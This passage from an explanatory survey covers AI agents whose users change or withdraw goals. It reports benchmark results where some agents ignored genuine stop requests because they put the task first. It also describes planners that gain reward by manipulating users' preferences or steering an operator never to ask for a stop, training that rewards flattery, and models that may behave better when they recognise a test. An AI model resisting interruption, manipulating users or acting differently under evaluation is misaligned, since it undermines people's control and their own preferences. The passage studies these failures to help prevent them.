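| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

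Without a signature to check, Gemini usually obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests, but also 23% of the genuine ones. Most models complied with genuine requests more often when they could check a signature, though the comparison isn't exact, because the runs without the check used only one interruption point for each task and type of request.

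Doubt about who sent the request doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In about a quarter of the non-compliant responses, the model's stated reason was that the task took priority. This resembles the coffee robot's reasoning, but Biyani and colleagues caution that stated reasons don't establish why a model acted as it did. In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" action, so confusion about the options may explain some of the failures.

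In all three collections, the models complied most often when the request said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the result. On SWE-chat, they failed to comply with such requests 0.3% of the time. Of the six types of request, this one is the closest to the case of a user who no longer wants coffee.

The models may have behaved better because they recognised a test. Two other language models rated how likely the transcripts were to be evaluations, and the benchmark transcripts received average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat transcripts scored 0.79, about the same as transcripts from real use. The tests also cover only goals that a user supplied in the conversation, and only what a model does once a request arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop.

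## Users whose preferences the planner can change

Preference influence occurs when a machine's actions change what a person wants, as when it manipulates an operator into never asking for a stop. This is a problem even for a planner that always serves the user's current wishes, because it can score higher by changing a wish than by fulfilling it.

Suppose the office robot knows which drink its user wants. It earns 10 points for bringing that drink, whichever it is, and loses 1 point for each step it takes. Coffee is 4 steps away and tea is 9. The user wants tea, so fetching it would score 1. But the robot could first mention that the tea bags are two years old, which would lose it 1 point, and its world model predicts that the user would then ask for coffee. That plan scores 10 − 4 − 1 = 5. The user gets the coffee they now want, and the robot's score doesn't show that anything went wrong.

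The belief update described earlier allows for a 5% chance that the user's goal switches at each step, which keeps the robot's estimate of that goal up to date. But it treats the switch as outside the robot's control. If the robot's actions can cause a switch, a more accurate model of the user also lets the planner predict which remarks would cause one.

### A decision process in which the person changes too

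Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this situation with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle$$

$S$ and $A$ are the states and actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ covers everything that affects how the person judges an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition function $T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$ gives the probabilities for the next states of the world and the person, so an action can change either.

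Each step here has a separate score for every cognitive state the user could be in, rather than the single score of an ordinary decision process, because people have views about what should happen to them even at times when they would think differently. For example, someone can object today to a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it.

Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the total reward to expect from policy $\pi$, as scored by $\theta$, over the horizon $H$ (the number of steps the planner counts). A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if no other policy has a higher $EU_\theta$. The process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, so that each policy falls short of the best by at least one of them:

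$$\text{for every }\pi\text{ there is a }\theta\in\Theta\text{ with}\quad EU_\theta(\pi)<\max_{\pi'}EU_\theta(\pi')$$

We can't avoid this by making $\theta$ part of the state and writing a single reward function that depends on it. Whoever writes that function still has to decide whether to evaluate each step by the preferences the person had before it, after it or at some other time.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

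In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows:

| Action | Natural Bob | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

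Natural Bob never wants to see this content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the planner maximises Bob's approval from moment to moment, scoring each step by the preferences he has at the time. Bob starts in his natural state, so the first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores 100.

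| Horizon (steps) | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracy theories throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Whenever the planner looks more than two steps ahead, it converts Bob. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue roughly the same objective, because they value each click by what the user wanted when clicking.

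Someone might object that −100 is too small, and that if the conversion is so bad, natural Bob's score should become more negative as the horizon lengthens. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and this escalation has no obvious stopping point. The planner is adding scores from two people who may not be using the same scale.

Adding up the scores from each step can even lead to a plan that both versions of a person reject. In another of the paper's examples, a person's original self gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, while the influenced self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points, but the influenced self scores both options higher. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185.

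The numbers in Bob's table also fit the case of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch when an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Many people would accept nudging Diana but not converting Bob. Since the two decision processes are mathematically identical, a rule that considers only states, actions and rewards has to treat them alike. A designer could add the missing differences to the model, such as how the change comes about, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this for every situation a general assistant would face.

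### Keeping to the preferences a person started with

Another option is to score every step by the person's initial preferences, $\theta_0$. The planner would then leave natural Bob alone, because his later enthusiasm would add nothing to its score.

This fails in an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until his AI assistant motivates him, and once he becomes a poet, he dislikes the life. The best plan by his initial preferences is still to make him a poet and keep encouraging him to remain one. Derek would then score every step at −10, or −1,000 over 100 steps. The planner doesn't count these scores, so it would choose the same plan if they were −10,000 each. The change in Derek's preferences is a side effect of giving him the life he initially values most.

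Initial preferences can also become locked in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best plan is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he stops believing the theories. Relearning his preferences periodically may not help, because if Bob has seen nothing but conspiracy theories, he will probably ask for more. Carroll and colleagues give the similar case of a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns when the user would otherwise have come to question them.

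Their version of the cooking game Overcooked shows how a robot might do this physically. The player enjoys delivering onions or plates, and doing either task makes them like it more. If the player starts out caring only about plates, a robot that serves initial preferences has a reason to keep them away from the onions, in case they come to like that job. A robot that serves moment-by-moment preferences has a reason to steer them toward onions, because each dish needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes onions can earn up to two more points per dish. This robot may block the plates until the player gives in and starts carrying onions.

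### Long and short horizons

A shorter horizon would have protected Bob, so we might hope to prevent influence by limiting how far ahead the planner looks. To examine this, Carroll and colleagues define a policy as influencing a person if it changes the probabilities of how their preferences develop, compared with doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition includes influence that is only a side effect.

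Their theorem concerns a person who starts with preferences $\theta_0$ in state $s_0$, and whom one particular action would switch permanently to $\theta_1$. There are finitely many states, and every action has a certain outcome. Let $\bar r$ be the average moment-by-moment reward per step over an endless run, $s_1$ the state just after the switch, and $\Pi_0$ the set of policies that never cause it. Suppose that, for some policy $\pi$ and some positive $\epsilon$,

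$$\bar r(\pi,s_1,\theta_1)-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_0}\bar r(\pi',s_0,\theta_0)>\epsilon$$

Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises moment-by-moment reward causes the switch. The switch lowers reward once but raises it at every later step, so the gains eventually outweigh any finite loss. Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem because he can change back, but the arithmetic is the same. The first exposure loses 110 points compared with doing nothing, and each later one gains 90. Even if natural Bob scored the first exposure at minus one million, the planner would still convert him given a horizon of about 11,000 steps.

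Short horizons have the opposite problem, which the paper illustrates with clickbait. To give the example some numbers, suppose a trusting reader scores ordinary news at 5 and clickbait at 8. After one piece of clickbait, the reader becomes disillusioned for good and scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A planner that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. It then earns only 1 point on each of the next nine steps, for a total of 17, when ordinary news would have earned 50. A planner that looks ten steps ahead offers news nine times and then clickbait, for 53 points, because the reader's disillusionment then affects only scores beyond its horizon.

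A longer horizon therefore makes the planner count some of the long-term downsides of influence. It also gives the planner more time to recover the initial loss and to carry out kinds of influence that take many steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could make it worthwhile for a recommender to encourage addictive habits, which take longer to form.

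It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on the predicted watch time for the whole session. That prediction depends on which videos the system will recommend next. If engineers repeatedly deploy such a system, collect data and retrain the predictor, they are in effect using a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues show that this process eventually produces the same policy as a planner with a long horizon, provided the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable.

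### Eight notions of alignment

If no horizon is safe, the designer has to choose more carefully whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, five of which have not appeared yet. In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing, and $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of cognitive states the person goes through. Bob starts in his natural state, and ordinary news counts as doing nothing.

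| Objective | What the planner maximises | Bob | Derek | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$ | Converts him | Leaves him alone | At the last step only |
| Final reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_H}(t)\right]$ | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | No |
| Initial reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)\right]$ | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Yes |
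| Natural shifts reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)\right]$ | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, subject to $P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)=P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})$ | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No |
| Myopic reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(t)\right]$, the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Yes |
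| Privileged reward | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)\right]$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ | Depends on $\theta^*$ |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable $\theta$ scores below doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | No |

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment is the best judge of it, but this ignores how they came to judge it that way. The case for initial reward is that a planner has no reason to change a user's preferences if doing so can't increase its reward, but Derek shows that it may change them anyway.

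Final reward reflects the belief that people judge best in hindsight. It gives the planner even more freedom than real-time reward, because only the person's last opinion counts. Even with a horizon of one step, the planner gains by showing Bob a conspiracy theory, because he then scores the step at 100, compared with 10 if the system does nothing. The planner stops encouraging Derek at the last step, presumably so that he becomes ambitious again in time to look back with approval. A more ordinary case is a user who asks an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise the user's eventual satisfaction might score higher by soothing their worries about health.

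Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the common method of training language models on people's comparisons of their responses. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to final reward, under some simplifying assumptions, because the person judges a response after reading it. The model can therefore gain by persuading or flattering them. If we treat each response as a single step, the method looks more like myopic reward.

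The natural shifts reward uses the preferences the person would have had without the system. This avoids locking in their initial preferences, because people change their minds anyway. But the system can no longer help someone develop better preferences than they would have developed alone. It also fails in Derek's case. He would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the planner still makes him a poet.

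Under constrained real-time reward, the planner maximises approval but may not influence the user's preferences at all. It behaves well in all three examples, but only by doing nothing. The same rule would prevent a tutor or therapist from changing how anyone thinks.

Myopic reward counts only immediate results, so the planner has no incentive to change users' preferences for later gain. This approach fails for the reasons already given, and it also rules out plans that need several steps to produce a benefit.

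Privileged reward requires the designer to pick one set of preferences as the right one, such as those the person would have if they were better informed. This works if the designer chooses well, but the right choice may be different for Bob and Diana. Even a sensible choice can have unwelcome results. If the designer decides that Derek's ambition represents the real Derek, the planner again makes him miserable.

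ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, permits influence only if every cognitive state the person could reach approves. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

The planner chooses a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one $\theta$ without being worse for another. For example, suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is worst. The planner may therefore encourage either career. The rule extends a test by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who suggested that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it before and after.

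The drawback is that a single objection blocks a policy. Inaction always passes, since the test compares it with itself, but no other policy passes in Bob's or Diana's case. The objection may come from a version of the person that only manipulation could produce. If a system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it is not allowed to do anything for natural Bob that the conspiracy theorist would rate as worse than inaction. A system that can change people in more ways therefore faces more possible selves who can object.

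All of this assumes the designer already knows every reward function and how people move between them. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the choice remains difficult even with full knowledge. They think there may be no correct objective, only acceptable compromises like those people make when they help each other.

### Doubts that there is a utility function to track

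Every notion in the table assumes that a person's preferences at any one moment form a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that they may not, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function puts all outcomes on a single scale, so if Berlin is right, no such function can completely represent a person's values. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function its user has, but not the possibility that the user has none.

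Spizzirri adds that records of what people chose can't establish what they ought to value, and that using a system changes what words like "consent" mean. Suppose an assistant's training favours behaviour that makes users trust it, because trusting users are easier to help. Users who come to trust it this way may approve actions they would otherwise have refused. Their approval would meet the designers' written definition of consent, though perhaps not in the sense the designers cared about.

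Carroll and colleagues accept part of this. They doubt that a person has one true reward function, and they treat each $R_\theta$ as the output of the best method of learning preferences available at the time. ParetoUD also avoids comparing one self's points with another's. But it still requires each self to rank any policy against doing nothing, and if Berlin is right, some of these comparisons may have no answer.

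Spizzirri recommends that designers of a limited, closely monitored tool keep a fixed specification and make sure it is correct. For an autonomous system, Spizzirri considers even frequent retraining insufficient, because the system would pursue a fixed target between updates. Spizzirri instead proposes an "open specification", in which the system forms its values through continuing contact with people and with the real consequences of its actions. The system could revise the concepts behind those values as well as the weight it gives them.

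The proposal is hard to assess because nobody has built such a system, and Spizzirri leaves the design and tests to later papers. The proposal may also make it harder to control how the system influences users' preferences. If the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, Bob's reactions would help form its values. Spizzirri acknowledges that someone could manipulate the process, that the system would still have to choose when values conflict, and that the rules for monitoring it could become fixed too.

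### Limits on how preferences form

Some critics think that ParetoUD is too cautious. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence is natural and unavoidable, so a rule that usually recommends inaction is of little practical use. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants through practical goals and long-term commitments to basic values, and as partly formed by the tools people use. They would have a designer estimate the user's well-being and let the system improve it within five limits:

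- The system shouldn't create too much conflict between the layers, for example by feeding a passing want that undermines a long-term commitment.
- At the end of the period, the user should still endorse what happened.
- The user's preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast because of the system.
- Factual errors that affect the user's preferences shouldn't grow.
- When the system is unsure what the user wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

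The third limit takes the form

$$\Delta_t=d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)\le\delta_{\max},\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, $\delta_{\max}$ limits the change at any one time and $B$ limits the total. The baseline policy $\pi_0$ might be minimal intervention or, for educational software, what a human tutor would do.

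These limits could distinguish Bob from Diana. The second doesn't protect Bob, because he endorses the change once converted. The third protects him if $B$ is small enough, but it also forbids nudging Diana to exercise if that would change her by the same amount. The fourth treats them differently because conspiracy theories add to Bob's factual errors, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't give Diana any false beliefs. The two decision processes were identical only because they left out such information.

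The formula for the third limit compares averages, however, so it can miss some influence. A system that was equally likely to push someone towards either political extreme could leave their expected position unchanged, so $\Delta_t$ would be zero. This would still count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares full probability distributions.

Kanwal and Tran leave the designer to choose the distance measure, the tolerances and the baseline. They add that minimal intervention is the wrong baseline when someone's preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction. A baseline is also difficult to estimate, but one way is to take the system away from a random group of users. They cite a study that did this with Facebook before the 2018 US election. People without access followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Such a study measures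 the effect of stopping, which may differ from the effect of never having started.

### Experiments with language models

*Tailored to you* (2026) reviews earlier research, mostly on recommender systems and advertising, which found that personalised systems can shape users' preferences instead of adapting to them. More recent experiments have looked for similar effects in conversations with language models.

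In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a person or an AI. They then randomly assigned each participant a human or AI partner. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another. Each pair exchanged messages for five minutes, and the human and AI listeners had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic. The analysis covered 944 people, 529 of whom talked to an AI.

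Participants rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

Because the researchers assigned partners at random, the two experiments are good evidence that a short conversation can change what people want. They don't show that either model was optimizing for this change. The change may not have been bad, since some participants may have discovered that AI was better at listening than they expected. That would be a change of belief, which still counts as a change in $\theta$, although Carroll and colleagues would prefer to model beliefs separately where possible. The incentive to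 change users' preferences would come from the training objective. If a firm rewarded a model for return visits over a long horizon, making users prefer AI to human company would raise the model's score.

Companies could also check how users' preferences change over longer periods. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people the instructions they had written in 2023 for how an AI should behave, asked whether these still represented their preferences, and let them make edits. This can show that someone has changed their mind, but researchers would need a comparison group, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, to tell whether they did so for their own reasons or because of the systems they had been using.

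## Language-model agents whose users revise the task

People who change their minds often say so. When the coffee robot's user said "tea, please", the planner's forecasts changed, but coffee was still worth 10 points. A language-model agent, meaning a language model that acts through tools over many steps, can respond to the same words by bringing tea, even if nobody wrote a rule for that case, because its task is a piece of text and the new message becomes part of it.

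### A task held as text

Before each action, the model receives a text called its context. This contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages and everything that has built up since, such as the agent's plans, its earlier actions and the output of its tools. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe the process in two formulas:

$$a_t\sim\mathcal{M}(\,\cdot\mid u_t,h_{t-1}),\qquad h_t=(h_{t-1},u_t,a_t)$$

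Here $u_t$ is the user's latest message, $h_{t-1}$ is the history before it, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $a_t$ is the agent's next action. Unlike the planner's formula, these formulas have no separate term for the specified objective, $\hat R$, so the user's request affects the next action only as part of the text the model reads.

This makes the agent easy to redirect. "I've had too much caffeine today" didn't trigger the planner's command rule, but a language model processes it like any other sentence. (If the model only writes a formal goal for a separate planner, the planner keeps the old goal until the model writes a new one.) However, the second formula only adds to the history. After the user asks for tea, the request for coffee is still there, along with the plan to walk to the coffee machine. The coffee request is now a superseded instruction, meaning one that the user has since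 replaced or withdrawn. Only the later message shows that it no longer applies, and the model has to work this out again at every step.

An agent can keep acting on the history in its context even when it has no task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task with "xxxx", kept the history and the latest observation, and let the model either act or ask a question. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of its responses in a text-based household, 36.7% in a simulated science lab and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. Some models acted even after writing that the task was missing. Acting wasn't always unreasonable, because the history sometimes gave a strong clue about the next step. But an agent that continues without a task could also keep pursuing one that the user has dropped.

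### Conversations built backwards

Tack and colleagues tested how well models follow a task that changes during a conversation. For example, a user who asks for a restaurant in New York might then reveal a detail ("I'm vegan"), revise one ("Brooklyn, actually") or switch to a related task ("book me a table"), with the earlier details carrying over.

Marking such conversations is difficult because someone has to decide the right answer after every change. The researchers avoided this by starting with an existing test question and working backwards. An example would be "A café sells 48 cups of tea at £3 each. How much does it earn?"

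1. The conversation has to end with this question and all its details in force, so the original answer, £144, is still correct.
2. The software spreads the details over several messages.
3. It invents a wrong value, such as 40 cups, for the user to give first and correct later.
4. It invents an earlier question on the same subject, such as how many tea bags the café needs, for the user to move on from.

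The main test used six changes, two of each type. It included 200 arithmetic problems, 100 database queries, 100 difficult web searches and 50 software repairs. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the nine models each got right, first with the whole task in one message and then after six changes.

| Model | Arithmetic | Database queries | Web search | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
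| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

Oddly, GPT-5.5's performance fell most on the easiest problems. Its score on software repairs fell by three tasks out of 50, which could be chance. An agent repairing software can also reread the files after each message, which may make up for some confusion about the conversation.

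GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero on software repairs after six changes, but this is weak evidence that they lost track of the task. Each agent could make 100 tool calls per message, and several, including GPT-5.1, used them all, mostly on searching and reading files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 also tended to hit this limit, so they were given 200 calls, and they solved 72% and 76% of the tasks.

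Simple corrections had little effect on accuracy. On arithmetic, GPT-5.5 got 97.0% right after two details were revised and 96.0% after two were revealed late, but only 87.5% after two switches of task. Asked to state what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.1 was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches. A switch is harder because the model has to drop the old question but keep the details that still matter. Accuracy fell further if the user revealed or revised something after the switch.

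GPT-5.1 scored lower when users made more changes to the task, but not when conversations only got longer. It scored 87.0% in conversations of four messages, 87.5% when three repeated messages were added, and 82.0% with seven messages and six real changes. Letting it reason before answering made almost no difference. Training may help more, since a small model, Qwen3-4B, improved from 64% to 76% after a short period of training on such conversations, without getting worse at single questions.

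### Replaced and withdrawn requirements

A wrong answer in these conversations might come from an outdated detail or from some other slip. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, designed a benchmark called IntentFlux to make outdated details matter. It treats the task as a set of requirements $G_t$, which the user can edit in three ways:

$$\text{Add}(g):\; G_{t+1}=G_t\cup\{g\}$$
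$$\text{Delete}(g):\; G_{t+1}=G_t\setminus\{g\}$$
$$\text{Replace}(g,g'):\; G_{t+1}=(G_t\setminus\{g\})\cup\{g'\}$$

Suppose the office user asks for coffee at their desk, adds a biscuit, changes the coffee to tea and then says to forget the biscuit. The final requirements are tea and delivery to the desk. Coffee is a value the user replaced, and the biscuit is a requirement they withdrew. IntentFlux includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the final answer's score.

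The researchers turned 125 tasks into such dialogues at three levels of difficulty. The tasks included programming, arithmetic, database queries and summaries. At the end of each dialogue, the simulated user asked for the answer without restating the task. The table shows how often each model's answer was completely correct.

| Model | Whole task in one message | Easy dialogue | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
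| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | 34.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| HY3 | 59.2% | 32.8% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2% | 28.8% | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 36.8% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6% | 36.8% | 30.4% | 23.2% |

The scores in the first column look low because 42 of the tasks involve summaries or descriptions, on which a perfect mark is very hard to get, and Gemini never got one. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks when it had the whole task in one message, and 33 of them in the hard dialogues.

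On average, more than half of the total drop had already happened in the easy dialogues. In a larger set of dialogues built the same way, the easy ones averaged only about one replaced value and 0.6 withdrawn requirements. The hard ones averaged 2.2 replaced values and 2.5 withdrawn requirements, spread over 37 turns.

To test whether length alone caused the lower scores, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B dialogues with the same number of turns but no revisions. The user stated the final requirements at the start, then kept confirming that nothing had changed. The average score, which gives credit for partly correct answers, was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in long dialogues without revisions and 0.469 in long dialogues with revisions. Length therefore explains little of the loss overall, although arithmetic was an exception, scoring 0.667 in both kinds of long dialogue. Because the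 control dialogues stated everything at once, the comparison cannot separate the harm caused by outdated requirements from the harm caused by having to collect the current ones from many messages.

Some errors didn't involve following an old instruction. Agents often correctly left out requirements that the user had deleted. When the task was to call a software function, a common mistake was to accept a replacement value but put it in the wrong field.

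In a separate test, the agent used live tools to handle tasks such as deliveries and travel bookings. Its average score was 0.697 with a complete request, 0.594 when the request changed, and 0.720 when it changed but the user restated the whole task at the end. The share of completely correct results was 19% in all three cases, so the scores differed only in partial credit. Still, repeating the full request after several changes takes the user little effort and seems to help.

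### Rebuilding the list

The agent could also maintain the list itself. Zhang, Cao and colleagues built a system, StateForge, that does this. After each message, a language model acting as a tracker updates a list of the requirements still in force. The list separates the user's requirements from what the agent has inferred from them. If the user asked for a latte, the agent may have inferred that it needs to stop at the fridge for milk. When the user switches to black tea, the tracker removes both the latte and the stop at the fridge. The agent then receives the updated list just before the latest message, with the full dialogue still in its context. A final step checks that the answer is in the right format.

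The researchers compared StateForge with two existing systems that shorten the history, running all of them on the medium dialogues with Qwen3.5-122B.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Dialogue alone | 0.367 |
| Rolling summary | 0.354 |
| Compressed history | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| Dialogue plus the true list | 0.549 |
| Whole task in one message | 0.778 |

Shortening the history didn't reliably help, perhaps because a summary can preserve both the old value and the new one. StateForge recovered 0.100 of the 0.411 points lost, and a perfect tracker would have recovered another 0.082. The agent lost the remaining 0.229 points even with a correct list of what the user wanted. Tack and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. When they restated the user's full current request at every turn, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after task switches rose from 65% to 75%,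 still short of the 80% it scored with a single message.

When someone replaces an explicit planner's goal, the old goal no longer affects the search. Adding an accurate list of the current requirements to a language-model agent's context leaves the old requirements there, along with the work based on them. Deleting the dialogue and keeping only the list would turn the task back into a single message, but the agent would also lose whatever it had learned or done.

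The benefit of StateForge's list itself is uncertain. In another run, StateForge scored 0.428, while a simpler system that used as many model calls and as much text just to recap the conversation scored 0.441. The difference could easily be due to chance, so any careful recap may work about as well. The tracker doesn't need to be large. One with 9 billion parameters did about as well as one with 122 billion, though one with 2 billion did much worse until the researchers trained it for the job.

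*StateWise* (2026) trains models to keep a second list, of requirements that the user has revoked or replaced. A conversation passes its tests only if every response meets all the current requirements and none returns to an old one. This measure is useful because an agent told not to bring a biscuit after all may comply at first and then bring one ten messages later.

### Changes after the work has started

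In most of these dialogues, the agent mainly has to give the right answer at the end, but an agent that operates websites may already have filled in forms or changed settings when the user interrupts. Zou, Miao and colleagues studied this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) using InterruptBench, which contains 165 tasks on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. They recorded an agent carrying out the initial request. They then replayed the recording, usually up to 60% of the way through, inserted the user's update and let the agent continue. Each update was an addition, which supplies a missing detail, a revision, which corrects a wrong one, or a retraction, which removes an unnecessary one.

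The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, alongside runs that never received the update.

| Type of update | Solved with the update | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 55% | 13% |
| Revision | 54% | 2% |
| Retraction | 52% | 30% |

The agent used the updates, mostly within ten actions of the interruption. The comparison doesn't show how much the interruption hurt performance, because no run started with the complete request. Opus 4.5 did no worse when interrupted later, solving 47% of tasks when the update came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four fifths of the way through.

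One failure shows that an instruction the user has replaced can persist outside the agent's context, in this case on a web page. The user asked to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University, then changed the starting point to Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point on the map page and reported times for the old route. In the successful run, it changed the field and had the site recalculate the route. Even a perfect list of requirements would not have been enough, because the agent also had to find and redo what it had done under the old instruction.

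None of these updates made earlier work useless, so InterruptBench covers only the milder cases. It doesn't test what an agent does if the user changes their mind after the agent has placed an order it can't cancel.

An earlier benchmark shows why the definition of adapting matters. Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, wrote 315 customer-service tasks in which the user changes goals. They counted an agent as recovering from a change if it acknowledged the new goal and didn't pass the customer to a human, whether or not it achieved the goal. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. An agent that said "Starting from Randyland, then" and reported the old times would also have counted as recovering.

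More recent models still have trouble with changing web tasks. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in October on 181 tasks that the user revises at set stages, for example once the agent has seen the first search results. Some revisions are conditional. A user looking for a daytime flight might say that an overnight one is acceptable if daytime flights cost over $150 more, so the agent has to check the prices to find out whether the exception applies.

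| Model | Requirements met, on average | Tasks with every requirement met | Suitable response right after a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 69.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 68.8% |

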